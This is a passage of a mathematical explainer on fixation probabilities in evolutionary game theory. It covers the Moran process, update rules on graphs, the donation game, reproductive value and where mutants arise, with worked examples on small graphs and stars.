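# Fixation probabilities and what it means for selection to favour one strategy over another in structured populations

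## Two types competing in a finite population

A fixation probability is the chance that a new type, starting from a single individual, spreads until every member of a population belongs to it. Population geneticists first calculated these probabilities for genes. Evolutionary game theorists study behaviour whose success depends on what others do, and they now calculate fixation probabilities for strategies, which are inherited or imitated ways of acting, such as helping a neighbour or withholding help. These populations are finite and many are structured, meaning that an individual's position determines whom it meets and whose offspring can replace it.

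Classical evolutionary game theory had little use for the idea, because it assumed an infinite population. Write x for the share of type A, the rest being type B, and f_A and f_B for the fitness of the two types, the rate at which their members reproduce. The standard model, the replicator equation, is then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B)

A's share x grows as long as A is the fitter type, but fitness may change with x, so A need not take over. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) lists three typical outcomes: one type takes over from any starting share, the two settle into a stable mixture, or each type wins if it starts out common enough. In all three, the starting share and the fitnesses determine the result, and chance plays no part.

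In a finite population, births and deaths are chance events, so a short run of bad luck can wipe out a rare type however fit it is. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, point out that even when two types have equal fitness, one eventually replaces the other. When their fitness differs, the less fit type still sometimes wins.

J. B. S. Haldane found in 1927 that a new gene with a small advantage s, in a very large population, survives with a probability of about 2s, so a gene that raises reproductive success by one per cent disappears about 98 times in 100. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, credits Ronald Fisher with the first quantitative treatment, in 1922, and recovers Haldane's result from a more general formula. That formula gives the chance of fixation from any starting frequency, for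 harmful genes as well as useful ones. Because a gene with a small advantage usually disappears and a harmful one occasionally becomes fixed, a single contest reveals very little about which one selection favours, and the claim that selection favours A has to be about probabilities.

### The Moran process

Kimura treated the frequency of a gene as a continuous quantity, an approximation suited to large populations. Game theorists mostly use a simpler model that can be solved exactly for any population size. It comes from a 1958 paper by the statistician P. A. P. Moran, who modified an earlier model of Sewall Wright's by letting births and deaths happen one at a time, so that generations overlap.

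The population has N individuals, of whom i are of type A. At each time step one individual reproduces, and each individual's chance of being that parent is proportional to its fitness. The offspring has its parent's type. One individual then dies, each with the same chance 1/N, and the offspring takes the empty place. N therefore stays constant, and i can change by at most one. It goes up when an A reproduces and a B dies:

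P(i → i + 1) = [i f_A / (i f_A + (N − i) f_B)] × (N − i)/N

It goes down when a B reproduces and an A dies:

P(i → i − 1) = [(N − i) f_B / (i f_A + (N − i) f_B)] × i/N

In the remaining cases parent and victim have the same type, and nothing changes. The population here is well-mixed: anyone's offspring can replace anyone.

A less fit type can still take over a population. Consider a population of three, with one A of fitness 1/2 and two Bs of fitness 1. The A reproduces with probability 0.5/2.5 = 1/5, and a B dies with probability 2/3, so the number of As rises with probability 2/15. It falls with probability 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15. When the number of As changes, it therefore rises with probability 1/3. The same is true when there are two As, where the probabilities of a rise and a fall are 1/6 and 1/3. Let x₁ and x₂ be A's chances of taking over from one individual and from two. Then x₁ = x₂/3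 and x₂ = 1/3 + 2x₁/3, which gives x₁ = 1/7. If A were as fit as B, its chance would be 1/3, because under neutral drift (change by chance alone) each of the three individuals is equally likely to become the ancestor of all. Halving A's fitness therefore reduces its chance of taking over by more than half.

### Birth-death and death-birth updating

Theorists give the population a structure by placing each individual on a vertex of a graph and letting offspring move only along the edges. Erez Lieberman, Christoph Hauert and Martin Nowak introduced this approach, evolutionary graph theory, in 2005. *Measures of success in a class of evolutionary models* (Allen and Tarnita, 2012) uses their model as one of two running examples to illustrate a general theory of evolution in populations of fixed size and structure.

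On a graph, the order of birth and death matters. Under birth-death updating, a parent is drawn from the whole population with probability proportional to fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies first, and its neighbours compete to fill the place with probability proportional to fitness. *Exact fixation probabilities for the Birth-Death and Death-Birth frequency-dependent Moran processes* (2020) describes the two rules as the same pair of lotteries held in opposite orders. Some papers, including *Exact numerical calculation of fixation probability and time on graphs* (2015), write "Birth-death" and "death-Birth", capitalising the step that depends on fitness.

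The difference between the rules is easy to work out on a line of three vertices, a centre and two ends. Suppose a single A with fitness r is at one end, and Bs with fitness 1 are at the other two vertices. Under birth-death updating, the A reproduces with probability r/(r + 2), and its offspring always replaces the B at the centre, giving two As. The centre B reproduces with probability 1/(r + 2), and its offspring is equally likely to go to either end, so the A dies with probability 1/(2(r + 2)). If the B at the far end reproduces, its offspring replaces the centre B and the number of As doesn't change.

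Under death-birth updating, each individual dies with probability 1/3. If the A dies, a B replaces it, because its only neighbour is the B at the centre. If the centre dies, the A at one end competes with the B at the other to replace it, and wins with probability r/(r + 1). The same reasoning for an A at the centre gives the remaining entries in the table.

| Where the single A is | Update rule | Chance that a second A appears in the next step | Chance that A dies out in the next step |
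|---|---|---|---|
| End | Birth-death | r/(r + 2) | 1/(2(r + 2)) |
| End | Death-birth | r/(3(r + 1)) | 1/3 |
| Centre | Birth-death | r/(r + 2) | 2/(r + 2) |
| Centre | Death-birth | 2/3 | 1/3 |

When r = 1, neither type has an advantage. A single A at an end is then twice as likely to spread as to be replaced under birth-death updating, and half as likely under death-birth updating. These ratios are reversed for a single A at the centre. Both ends can send offspring only to the centre, so under birth-death updating the individual there is replaced more often than one at an end. Under death-birth updating, every individual is equally likely to die, but the centre's offspring fill either end when it becomes vacant.

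The bottom row does not contain r because an end has only one neighbour, and when the occupant of an end dies, that neighbour's offspring takes the place whatever the neighbour's fitness. More generally, only the neighbours of the empty place compete on fitness under death-birth updating, whereas the whole population does under birth-death updating.

A well-mixed population corresponds to a complete graph, in which every vertex has an edge to every other. Birth-death updating on this graph is the Moran process described above, except that a newborn cannot replace its own parent. Allowing that replacement slows the process but does not change either type's fixation probability. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal give death-birth updating a non-biological interpretation as learning, in which a random individual reconsiders its strategy and copies a neighbour, preferring successful ones.

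### From payoffs to fitness

In the examples so far each type had a fixed fitness, but in a game an individual's success depends on whom it meets. A two-strategy game has four payoffs. An A earns a_AA against another A and a_AB against a B, while a B earns a_BA against an A and a_BB against another B. In 2004 Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues applied fixation probabilities to such games in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. Their main case was a lone player of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, in a population of players who always defect.

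If everyone in a well-mixed population plays everyone else, the average payoffs with i individuals of type A are

F_A = [a_AA(i − 1) + a_AB(N − i)] / (N − 1)

F_B = [a_BA i + a_BB(N − i − 1)] / (N − 1)

The terms i − 1 and N − i − 1 are there because no individual plays against itself. In a small population, this exclusion can reverse which type earns more, an effect separate from chance. Taylor and colleagues consider a game with a_AA = 3.1, a_AB = 1.02, a_BA = 3 and a_BB = 1. Here A does better than B against either opponent, and in an infinite population A takes over. In a finite population, however, a lone A never meets another A, while every B meets the A and earns 3 from it. The A averages 1.02 and each B averages 1 + 2/(N − 1), which is higher in any population smaller than 101.

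Much of the literature concerns one particular game. In the donation game an A, or cooperator, pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b > c > 0, and a B, or defector, gives nothing. So a_AA = b − c, a_AB = −c, a_BA = b and a_BB = 0. Two cooperators do better than two defectors, yet each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In a well-mixed population the formulas above give

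F_A − F_B = −c − b/(N − 1)

A cooperator's payoff is lower than a defector's by the same amount however many cooperators there are. The second term arises because a cooperator can receive help from one fewer cooperator than a defector can.

On a graph, individuals play only with their neighbours. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, add up the payoffs from all of an individual's neighbours. On the three-vertex line with cooperators at one end and in the centre, and a defector at the other end, the end cooperator earns b − c, the central cooperator earns b − 2c because it helps two neighbours, and the defector earns b.

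It remains to turn payoff into fitness. The usual rule is

fitness = 1 + δ × payoff

where the 1 stands for everything in an individual's life that has nothing to do with the game, and δ is the intensity of selection. Take a well-mixed population of ten with a single cooperator, and let b = 3 and c = 1. The cooperator's payoff is −1 and each defector's is 1/3. With δ = 0.01 their fitnesses are 0.99 and about 1.003, and the cooperator is the next parent with probability 9.88 per cent, against 10 per cent if the game did not count. With δ = 0.5 the figure drops to 4.5 per cent.

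The first of these is a case of weak selection, in which payoffs change reproduction only slightly. Theorists often take the limit as δ approaches zero, because complicated expressions for the fixation probability then become approximately linear in the payoffs. In a finite population, δ determines how much payoffs matter relative to chance, whereas in an infinite population it would affect only the speed of change, since it multiplies f_A − f_B without changing its sign.

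Real selection may not be weak, and a result proved for small δ may fail when δ is large. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal defend the assumption of weak selection for human affairs by arguing that people rarely have everything at stake in one game. This is plausible for everyday favours, but less so for a fight over food in a famine.

### Final states, and what mutation changes

All these models are Markov chains, so the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. In a well-mixed population, the number of As fully describes the state, so there are N + 1 states. On a graph, the state is the type at each vertex, so there are 2^N states, or eight on the three-vertex line.

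Without mutation, an all-A population stays all-A, because every parent is an A and no B can appear. The same is true of an all-B population. A state that a process cannot leave is called an absorbing state, and these two homogeneous states are the only ones.

The process also eventually reaches one of the two homogeneous states. On the three-vertex line, under birth-death updating and with equal fitnesses, the centre can fill both ends with its offspring in two steps. It reproduces in the first step with probability 1/3 and fills one end. In the second step, it reproduces with probability 1/3 and its offspring goes to the other end with probability 1/2. From any mixed state, the chance of reaching a homogeneous state within two steps is therefore at least 1 in 18. After 200 steps, the chance that the population is still mixed is at most (17/18)^100, or about 1 in 300, and this chance tends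 to zero as the number of steps grows.

Allen and Tarnita prove the general version. They need to assume that, from every position, some sequence of replacements would let the occupant's descendants fill the whole population. For the Moran process on a graph with two-way edges, it is enough that the graph is connected, as *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* (2024) notes. If the population consisted of two islands with no migration between them, one could stay all-A and the other all-B forever.

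With mutation, neither homogeneous state is permanent. In Allen and Tarnita's model, each newborn mutates with probability u, and a mutant becomes an A or a B with equal chance, regardless of its parent's type. An all-B population therefore produces an A from time to time, whose descendants occasionally take over. The stationary distribution is the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run. For any u above zero, it does not depend on where the population started.

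In a Moran process with two individuals of equal fitness, the population moves from all-B to the mixed state with probability u/2 per step, and from all-A to the mixed state with the same probability. From the mixed state it moves to all-A or all-B with probability 1/4 each. In the long run the population leaves all-B as often as it enters it, so the share of time in all-B times u/2 equals the share of time in the mixed state times 1/4. The same equation holds for all-A. The population therefore spends a share u/(1 + u) of its time in the mixed state and divides the rest equally between all-A and all-B. It is mixed about 9 per cent of the time at u = 0.1 and about 1 per cent at u = 0.01.

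Selection makes the split uneven, and larger populations spend more time mixed, but lowering the mutation rate still increases the time spent in the homogeneous states. Allen and Tarnita computed the distribution for ten individuals playing a game with payoffs of 6, 4, 7 and 5, which is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 plus a constant 5. Lowering u from 0.2 to 0.1 moved probability from the mixed states to all-A and all-B.

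When the mutation rate u is exactly 0, this notion no longer works because the stationary distribution is not unique. A population that starts as all-A or all-B stays that way, so any probability distribution over these two states is stationary. To compare the two types without mutation, one has to start from a mixed population and calculate the probability that each type takes over. The natural starting point is a population in which everyone is of one type except for a single mutant.

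## The fixation probability of a single mutant

A well-mixed population starts with one A and N − 1 Bs, and births and deaths continue with no further mutation. The number of As rises and falls until it reaches N or 0. The fixation probability of A, written ρ_A, is the chance that this number reaches N. The fixation probability of B, ρ_B, is the chance that a single B takes over a population of N − 1 As.

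The fixation probability of a single mutant is calculated assuming no further mutation. Otherwise, a second A could arise while the descendants of the first were dying out, and A could take over through the second mutant's descendants. The probabilities ρ_A and ρ_B need not add up to 1 because they refer to different starting populations, one with a single A among B individuals and the other with a single B among A individuals. The probability that a single A's lineage dies out is 1 − ρ_A.

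All positions are equivalent in a well-mixed population, but in a structured population the fixation probability can also depend on where the mutant arises, in which case a full definition has to average over positions.

### Deriving the formula

Let T_j⁺ be the chance that the number of As rises from j to j + 1 in the next step, and T_j⁻ the chance that it falls to j − 1. Let x_j be the chance that A eventually takes over when there are j As. Then x_0 = 0, x_N = 1, and ρ_A is x_1. For every j in between, the next step is a rise, a fall or no change, so

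x_j = T_j⁺ x_{j+1} + T_j⁻ x_{j−1} + (1 − T_j⁺ − T_j⁻) x_j

Subtracting x_j from both sides and rearranging gives

T_j⁺ (x_{j+1} − x_j) = T_j⁻ (x_j − x_{j−1})

Now write γ_j for T_j⁻/T_j⁺, which is above 1 if a fall is likelier than a rise, and d_j for x_j − x_{j−1}, the amount by which the j-th A improves A's chance of taking over. The equation becomes d_{j+1} = γ_j d_j. Since x_0 = 0, the first gain d_1 is ρ_A itself, the second is γ_1 ρ_A, the third is γ_1 γ_2 ρ_A, and so on. Together the N gains raise the chance from 0 to 1, so they add up to 1:

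ρ_A (1 + γ_1 + γ_1 γ_2 + … + γ_1 γ_2 ⋯ γ_{N−1}) = 1

In compact form,

ρ_A = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} ∏_{j=1}^{k} T_j⁻/T_j⁺)

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, set out this derivation and extend it to other starting points. If the population starts with i A individuals, A's fixation probability is the sum of the first i terms in the bracket divided by the sum of all the terms.

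In the Moran process, γ_j = f_B/f_A, with both fitnesses taken in the state with j As. This is because the formulas for a rise and a fall contain the same total fitness and the same factor j(N − j)/N, which cancel. In the earlier population of three, where A had half of B's fitness, γ_1 and γ_2 are both 2, so ρ_A = 1/(1 + 2 + 4) = 1/7, as before.

The derivation requires that the number of As describes the state completely and changes by at most one per step. In the Wright–Fisher process, the number can change by more than one because a whole generation is replaced at once, and Traulsen and Hauert note that an exact calculation is not possible there. The number of As also doesn't describe the state completely on most graphs or when three or more types are present. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) offers an approximation for three or more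 types.

### Why the ratio is simpler

A single B takes over exactly when the N − 1 As around it fail to. So ρ_B = 1 − x_{N−1}, which is the last gain, d_N, and equals γ_1 γ_2 ⋯ γ_{N−1} ρ_A. Dividing by ρ_A gives

ρ_B/ρ_A = ∏_{j=1}^{N−1} T_j⁻/T_j⁺

The sum cancels from the ratio because both probabilities have the same denominator, leaving a product with one factor for each mixed state. The order of the factors doesn't affect the ratio, but it does affect ρ_A and ρ_B separately. For example, in a population of three with γ_1 = 2 and γ_2 = 1/2, each type has a fixation probability of 1/4. Swapping the two values raises both probabilities to 2/5 and leaves the ratio at 1.

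The formula for the ratio can also be explained by comparing routes to fixation. In a population of three, the shortest way for a single A to take over is for the number of As to go 1 → 2 → 3, which has probability T_1⁺ T_2⁺. The shortest way for a single B to take over is 2 → 1 → 0, which has probability T_2⁻ T_1⁻. The second probability divided by the first is γ_1 γ_2. The longer route 1 → 2 → 1 → 2 → 3 corresponds to 2 → 1 → 2 → 1 → 0, and the detour multiplies both probabilities by T_1⁺ T_2⁻, so their quotient is still γ_1 γ_2. Every successful route for an A has a counterpart for a B, and the quotient is the same for every pair, so the total probabilities also have that quotient. The same argument works for any N.

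### The neutral value

Suppose now that A and B differ only in name. Without mutation, the whole population eventually descends from one of the N individuals alive at the start. In a well-mixed population under neutral drift, exchanging any two of those individuals leaves every probability unchanged, so all of them have the same chance of becoming the common ancestor. Exactly one of them will, so the chance is 1/N for each. A lone mutant takes over if it is that ancestor, and therefore

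ρ_A = ρ_B = 1/N

If a population of N individuals starts with i As, the chance that A takes over is i/N. In *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, McAvoy and Allen (2019) attribute the individuals' equal chances of taking over in the Moran process to the absence of population structure.

The general formula also gives 1/N under neutral drift. The number of mutants is then equally likely to rise or fall in every mixed state, so each γ_j is 1 and the bracket adds up to N. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) points out that this result holds for any neutral model of the kind described here, whether individuals reproduce or imitate one another.

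When a neutral mutant has fixation probability 1/N, the rate at which neutral mutations become fixed does not depend on population size, a well-known result in genetics. If each birth produces a new neutral mutation with probability u, a population of N acquires about Nu of them per generation. A fraction 1/N of these become fixed, so fixations occur at rate u per generation. Kimura used this result in his neutral theory to explain why proteins seem to change at a fairly steady pace, as *The Molecular Clock of Neutral Evolution Can Be Accelerated or Slowed* recounts.

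### A constant advantage of ten per cent

Let every A have fitness r and every B fitness 1, however many there are of each. Then γ_j = 1/r in every mixed state, the bracket is a geometric series, and the formulas become

ρ_A = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

ρ_B = (1 − r) / (1 − r^N)

ρ_A/ρ_B = r^(N−1)

For r = 1.1 and N = 10, ρ_A is about 0.148 and ρ_B about 0.063, against a neutral value of 0.1. A single mutant of the fitter type, A, still dies out about 85% of the time. The ratio ρ_A/ρ_B is 1.1⁹, or about 2.36. It is much larger than 1.1 because the population has nine mixed states and A's advantage contributes a factor of 1.1 in each.

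Larger populations affect the two probabilities very differently:

| N | ρ_A | ρ_B | Neutral value | ρ_A/ρ_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.063 | 0.100 | 2.36 |
| 30 | 0.096 | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.0000073 | 0.010 | about 12,500 |

A's chance of fixation falls slightly and levels off near 1 − 1/r, or 0.091. B's falls towards zero, which is why the ratio in the last row reaches 12,500. A lone A still dies out about ten times in eleven, so the high ratio does not mean that A is a strong invader.

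For a small advantage s, the limiting value 1 − 1/r is close to s, whereas Haldane's result was 2s. The chance of survival is half as large in the Moran process because the variance in an individual's lifetime number of offspring is about twice what Haldane assumed.

McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin (2013), in *Formal properties of the probability of fixation*, write the ratio as e^((N−1)s), where s is now the natural logarithm of r, and use it to improve approximations. Geneticists often replace the exact fixation probability with a simpler approximation, and some of these approximations set the probability to zero for harmful mutations. McCandlish and colleagues start from an approximation for advantageous mutations and choose the one for harmful mutations to give the correct ratio. With N = 100 and r = 1.1, dividing the limiting value 0.0909 by 1.1^99 gives 7.3 in a million for ρ_B, which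 matches the exact value in the table.

### A prisoner's dilemma

In a game the fitnesses change with the number of As, so the factors γ_j differ from state to state. Take the game from Allen and Tarnita's example, again with N = 10. A cooperator (A) earns 6 against a cooperator and 4 against a defector, and a defector (B) earns 7 and 5. Allen and Tarnita set fitness equal to payoff and, for simplicity, let each individual also play against itself. With j cooperators the average payoffs are

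F_A = [6j + 4(10 − j)]/10 = 4 + j/5

F_B = [7j + 5(10 − j)]/10 = 5 + j/5

Defectors always earn exactly 1 more. Their relative advantage shrinks as cooperators become more common, because everyone then earns more: γ_j = (25 + j)/(20 + j) falls from 1.24 with one cooperator to 1.17 with nine. Multiplying the nine factors gives

ρ_B/ρ_A = (26 × 27 × … × 34) / (21 × 22 × … × 29) ≈ 5.24

A lone defector is therefore about five times as likely to take over a population of cooperators as a lone cooperator is to take over a population of defectors. Calculating each probability requires the whole sum, which gives about 0.037 for the cooperator and 0.192 for the defector.

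Whether individuals play against themselves matters in a population this small. Without self-interaction, each cooperator plays one fewer game worth 6, and each defector plays one fewer game worth 5. The gap in average payoff widens from 1 to 11/9, and the ratio rises from 5.24 to about 7.6.

Some update rules make the ratio easier still to calculate. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2 × 2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, study a rule called pairwise comparison. A random individual compares its payoff with that of another random individual and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(β × (own payoff − other's payoff))), where β is the intensity of selection. Under this rule γ_j = e^(−β(F_A − F_B)). Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents, so

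ρ_B/ρ_A = exp[−β Σ_{j=1}^{N−1} (F_A − F_B)]

The ratio of the two fixation probabilities depends only on the sum of the payoff differences over the mixed states. In the prisoner's dilemma with self-interaction, the difference is −1 in all nine states, so the ratio is e^(9β). Each fixation probability on its own depends on more than this sum.

### Early growth, fitness and speed

A mutant's chance of spreading to a second individual before dying out is a poor guide to its chance of taking over. In the prisoner's dilemma with self-interaction, a lone cooperator has fitness 4.2 and each defector has 5.2, so the cooperator spreads before dying out with probability 4.2/9.4, or about 45 per cent. For a lone defector among cooperators, the probability is 54 per cent. The defector is only 1.2 times as likely to spread to a second individual, but 5.24 times as likely to take over, because its advantage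 continues through all the later states.

A mutant's fitness in a single state can even be misleading about whether selection favours its fixation. In the game with payoffs 3.1, 1.02, 3 and 1 from the previous section, a lone A earns less than the Bs in any population smaller than 101. Taylor and colleagues found that A's fixation probability nevertheless exceeds 1/N once the population is larger than 50. With N = 60, A is less fit than B until there are 12 As and fitter from then on. The later advantage outweighs the earlier disadvantage, so ρ_A is about 1.9 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for a neutral mutant.

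A mutant can also start out fitter than the residents and still have a fixation probability below 1/N. With payoffs 1.9, 1.1, 2 and 1 in a population of 20, a lone A is more than 4 per cent fitter than the Bs, but As lose this advantage once there are six of them. The fixation probability of a lone A is about 4.6 per cent, below the neutral 5 per cent. Taylor and colleagues therefore say that selection favours A "invading" B if a lone A is fitter than the Bs, and "replacing" B if ρ_A exceeds 1/N.

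Nowak and colleagues showed that a mutant can be less fit than the residents when rare and still have a high chance of fixation. Suppose an A receives a payoff of a_AB against a B, a B receives slightly more, a_BB, against another B, a B receives nothing against an A, and two As receive an enormous payoff from each other. In a large population, a lone A is less fit than the Bs, but once there are two As, they are almost certain to take over. The fixation probability of a single A approaches a_AB/(a_AB + a_BB), which is 47 per cent when a_AB = 0.9 and a_BB = 1. Few real interactions have payoffs like these, but the example shows that we cannot in general infer a mutant's chance of fixation from its fitness when rare.

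Biologists often predict whether a mutant will spread with an invasion analysis, which asks whether the mutant would increase when its share of the population is close to zero. Proulx and Day (2001), in *What can Invasion Analyses Tell us about Evolution under Stochasticity*, object that no mutant is ever that rare in a finite population, since even a single one makes up a share of 1/N. If a type declines below some threshold share and grows above it, and the threshold is lower than 1/N, a single mutant is already past the barrier that the analysis predicts will stop it. This error disappears once the population is large enough for 1/N to fall below the threshold. Proulx and Day add that when the environment varies from year to year, a mutant that does badly on average while rare may still become common if it has a run of good years first.

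Fixation probability also does not determine how long fixation takes. The paired routes in the derivation of the ratio have the same number of steps, so an A that takes over needs as long on average as a B that takes over, even when one succeeds thousands of times as often as the other. A mutant that is always fitter than its rivals has a higher fixation probability than a neutral one but can take longer to become fixed, as Altrock, Gokhale and Traulsen (2010) found in *Stochastic slowdown in evolutionary processes*.

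## How starting position changes the fixation probability

On a graph, a population of B with a single A can be in any of N states, one for each vertex the A might occupy, and A's chance of taking over can differ between them. On the three-vertex line in the first section, with birth-death updating and equal fitness, an A at an end was twice as likely to spread as to die out, while an A at the centre was half as likely to spread as to die out. A definition of ρ_A for such a population therefore has to specify how often mutants arise at each position.

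### States and the Fixation Axiom

A state on a graph lists the type at every vertex, so a graph with N vertices has 2^N states, which is 512 for nine vertices and more than a billion for thirty. Symmetry can reduce this number. A star has a central vertex, the hub, connected to all the other vertices, the leaves, which have no other edges. Swapping two leaves doesn't change the graph's structure, so Allen and Tarnita describe the state of a star by the type at the hub and the number of As among the leaves. A star with eight leaves then has 18 states instead of 512.

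*A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (Allen and McAvoy, 2018) gives a very general version of this description. Its basic unit is a site, which holds one copy of a gene. A bacterium has one site for a given gene, a human has two, and in bees, females have two and males have one. In each time step, some sites receive new copies, each from a parent site. Allen and McAvoy call this a replacement event. A model is a rule that gives the probability of every replacement event in every state. Mating, dispersal and payoffs affect the model only through these probabilities. The formalism covers only populations whose size and structure stay fixed.

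One type can take over only if some lineage can spread everywhere. Allen and McAvoy state this requirement as the Fixation Axiom. There must be at least one site whose copy can become the ancestor of every copy in the population through a finite sequence of replacement events that can occur in any state. The sequence must also include a replacement at that site.

Under the axiom, all-A and all-B are the only absorbing states, because the sequence can occur from any mixed state and leaves everyone with the type that was at the special site.

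Some directed graphs, on which offspring can move along an edge in only one direction, violate the axiom. A vertex is a root if offspring from other vertices can never reach it. If a graph has two roots, a lone mutant can never take over, because at least one root keeps its resident forever. Adlam and Nowak (2014), in *Universality of Fixation Probabilities in Randomly Structured Populations*, assign such graphs a fixation probability of zero. If there is one root and every other vertex is downstream of it, the root's lineage always takes over, however unfit its occupant, so a mutant placed at random succeeds with probability 1/N. This graph meets the first part of the axiom but not the second. Nothing ever replaces the occupant of the root, so a mutation that happens at birth cannot arise there, and evolution stops. Adlam and Nowak mention a proposal that tissues organise their cells in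 such hierarchies because this makes cancer less likely.

Allen and Tarnita's earlier version of the axiom required that the descendants of an individual in any position be able to take over the population. Allen and McAvoy only require this of at least one position, which allows for others whose occupants leave no lasting descendants, such as sterile worker insects.

### Reproductive value

The reproductive value of position i, written π_i, is the probability under neutral drift that the individual at i becomes the ancestor of the whole population. This is also the fixation probability of a neutral mutant at i. The values add up to 1 over all positions, as in McAvoy and Allen, whereas the earlier formalism scales them to average 1. If type A occupies several positions, its chance of taking over under neutral drift is the sum of the values of those positions, as *Reproductive Value in Graph-structured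 Populations* (2013) points out for graphs.

This additivity leads to equations for the values. Let e_ij be the probability that an offspring of the individual at i takes position j in the next step. A neutral A at i loses its position with probability Σ_j e_ji, and the loss costs it π_i. It gains position j with probability e_ij, and the gain is worth π_j. A's chance of taking over must equal its average chance one step later, so the expected loss equals the expected gain:

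π_i Σ_j e_ji = Σ_j e_ij π_j, for every i

These equations, together with the condition that the values add up to 1, determine all of the values. A graph of thirty vertices gives thirty unknowns, whereas a calculation that includes selection may involve a billion states.

On an undirected, unweighted graph, the solution depends only on each vertex's degree k_i, the number of neighbours it has. Under death-birth updating, the individual at vertex j dies with probability 1/N, and each of its k_j neighbours is equally likely to replace it, so e_ij = 1/(N k_j) for each neighbour i. If π_i is proportional to k_i, then i's expected gain from j, e_ij π_j, is proportional to k_j/(N k_j) = 1/N. Its expected loss to j, e_ji π_i, is proportional to k_i/(N k_i), which is also 1/N. Gain and loss cancel along every edge, so the equations hold.

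Under birth-death updating, the individual at i reproduces with probability 1/N and its offspring is equally likely to go to any of its k_i neighbours, so e_ij = 1/(N k_i). The solution is now a value proportional to 1/k_i. The gain and loss along each edge are then both proportional to 1/(N k_i k_j), so they cancel again.

Under death-birth updating, an individual with many neighbours has an advantage because it can compete for more vacancies, but under birth-death updating it has a disadvantage because more neighbours can replace it with their offspring. On the three-vertex line, the centre has a value of 1/2 and each end 1/4 under death-birth updating. Under birth-death updating, the centre has a value of 1/5 and each end 2/5.

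The difference can be much larger on a wheel, which consists of a hub joined to every vertex of a ring. If the ring has n vertices, the hub has degree n and the others have degree 3. Under death-birth updating, a neutral mutant at the hub takes over with probability n/(n + 3n) = 1/4, however large the wheel is. Under birth-death updating, the probability is 3/(n² + 3), which is about 0.0003 for a ring of 100 vertices.

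Allen and McAvoy credit Maciejewski with finding these values for unweighted graphs. The values also hold for undirected weighted graphs if a vertex's degree means the total weight of its edges. Degree alone does not determine the probabilities when offspring move more readily in one direction than the other. *Fixation location in structured populations* (Brewster, Lippner and colleagues, 2026) considers two well-mixed islands of equal size under birth-death updating. By its formula, if 20 per cent of the offspring born on island 1 move to island 2, and 5 per cent of those born on island 2 move to island 1, a neutral mutant on island 1 is four times as likely to take over as one on island 2.

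The definition of reproductive value relies on neutral drift. Allen and McAvoy extend it to models with selection by assuming that replacement events have the same probabilities in an all-A population as in an all-B population. They warn that this assumption can fail, for instance if A helps its bearers at some positions and harms them at others. The all-A and all-B populations may then give different reproductive values, with no obvious way to reconcile them.

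### A star with eight leaves

The hub of this star has degree 8 and each leaf has degree 1, so under birth-death updating the ratio of the hub's value to a leaf's is 1/8 to 1. The values of the hub and the eight leaves must add up to 1, so the hub's value is 1/65 and each leaf's is 8/65.

Counting As can be misleading here, because their expected number can change even without selection. A single neutral A at the hub spreads to a leaf with probability 1/9, when the hub reproduces, and is replaced with probability 8/9, when a leaf reproduces. The number of As therefore falls by 7/9 on average in the first step. If each A is weighted by the reproductive value of its position, the expected gain is 1/9 × 8/65 and the expected loss is 8/9 × 1/65, which are equal. Allen and McAvoy prove that reproductive values are the only weights, up to a common factor, that make the expected change under neutral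 drift zero in every state.

The starting position still matters if A has a constant fitness r different from 1. An A at the hub has probability r/(8 + r) of gaining a leaf before dying out. An A at a leaf has probability 8r/(8r + 1) of gaining the hub before dying out. In both cases the As then hold the hub and one leaf, so they have the same chance of taking over from there. A mutant at a leaf is therefore 8(8 + r)/(8r + 1) times as likely to take over as one at the hub. This factor is 8 for a neutral mutant, 4.7 for one that is twice as fit as the residents, and 13.6 for one that is half as fit.

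### Where mutants arise

To obtain a single fixation probability, theorists average over starting positions. The mutant-appearance distribution μ_A gives the probability μ_A(i) that a new A in an all-B population arises at position i. If ρ_A(i) is the chance that an A starting at i takes over, then

ρ_A = Σ_i μ_A(i) ρ_A(i)

ρ_B is defined the same way with the types exchanged, using the distribution μ_B of new B mutants in an all-A population. The two distributions can differ if payoffs affect how often the individual at each position is replaced. A later section covers this case.

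Two distributions for the mutant's starting vertex are common, and *Fixation probability and fixation time in structured populations* (2018) calls them uniform and temperature initialization. In uniform initialization, a mutant is equally likely to arise at every vertex. Temperature initialization runs one step of the process with residents only and puts the mutant where the new offspring lands. The temperature of a vertex measures how often offspring land on it. On an unweighted graph with birth-death updating, it is the sum of 1/k_j over the vertex's neighbours j. Temperatures average 1, so the probability that the mutant arises at a given vertex is that vertex's temperature divided by N. On the eight-leaf star, the hub has temperature 8 and probability 8/9, while each leaf has temperature 1/8 and probability 1/72.

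Uniform appearance suits mutations that occur during an individual's life, for instance through radiation, provided that the risk is the same everywhere, because every position is always occupied. Temperature-weighted appearance suits gene-copying errors at reproduction, because a position that receives more newborns also receives more mutants. Allen and Tarnita derive temperature-weighted appearance from their assumption that every newborn mutates with the same probability u. The chance of two mutants in one step is of order u², so when mutation is rare, nearly every new type starts from a single individual.

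When people imitate behaviour, uniform appearance naturally corresponds to invention, if everyone is equally likely to think of something new at any moment. Temperature-weighted appearance corresponds to mistakes in copying others, which are more common among people who often change what they do. In the learning version of death-birth updating, everyone reconsiders equally often, so the two assumptions are equivalent.

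The choice has a large effect on the eight-leaf star under birth-death updating. With temperature-weighted appearance, the neutral fixation probability is

ρ = 8/9 × 1/65 + 8 × 1/72 × 8/65 = 16/585 ≈ 0.027

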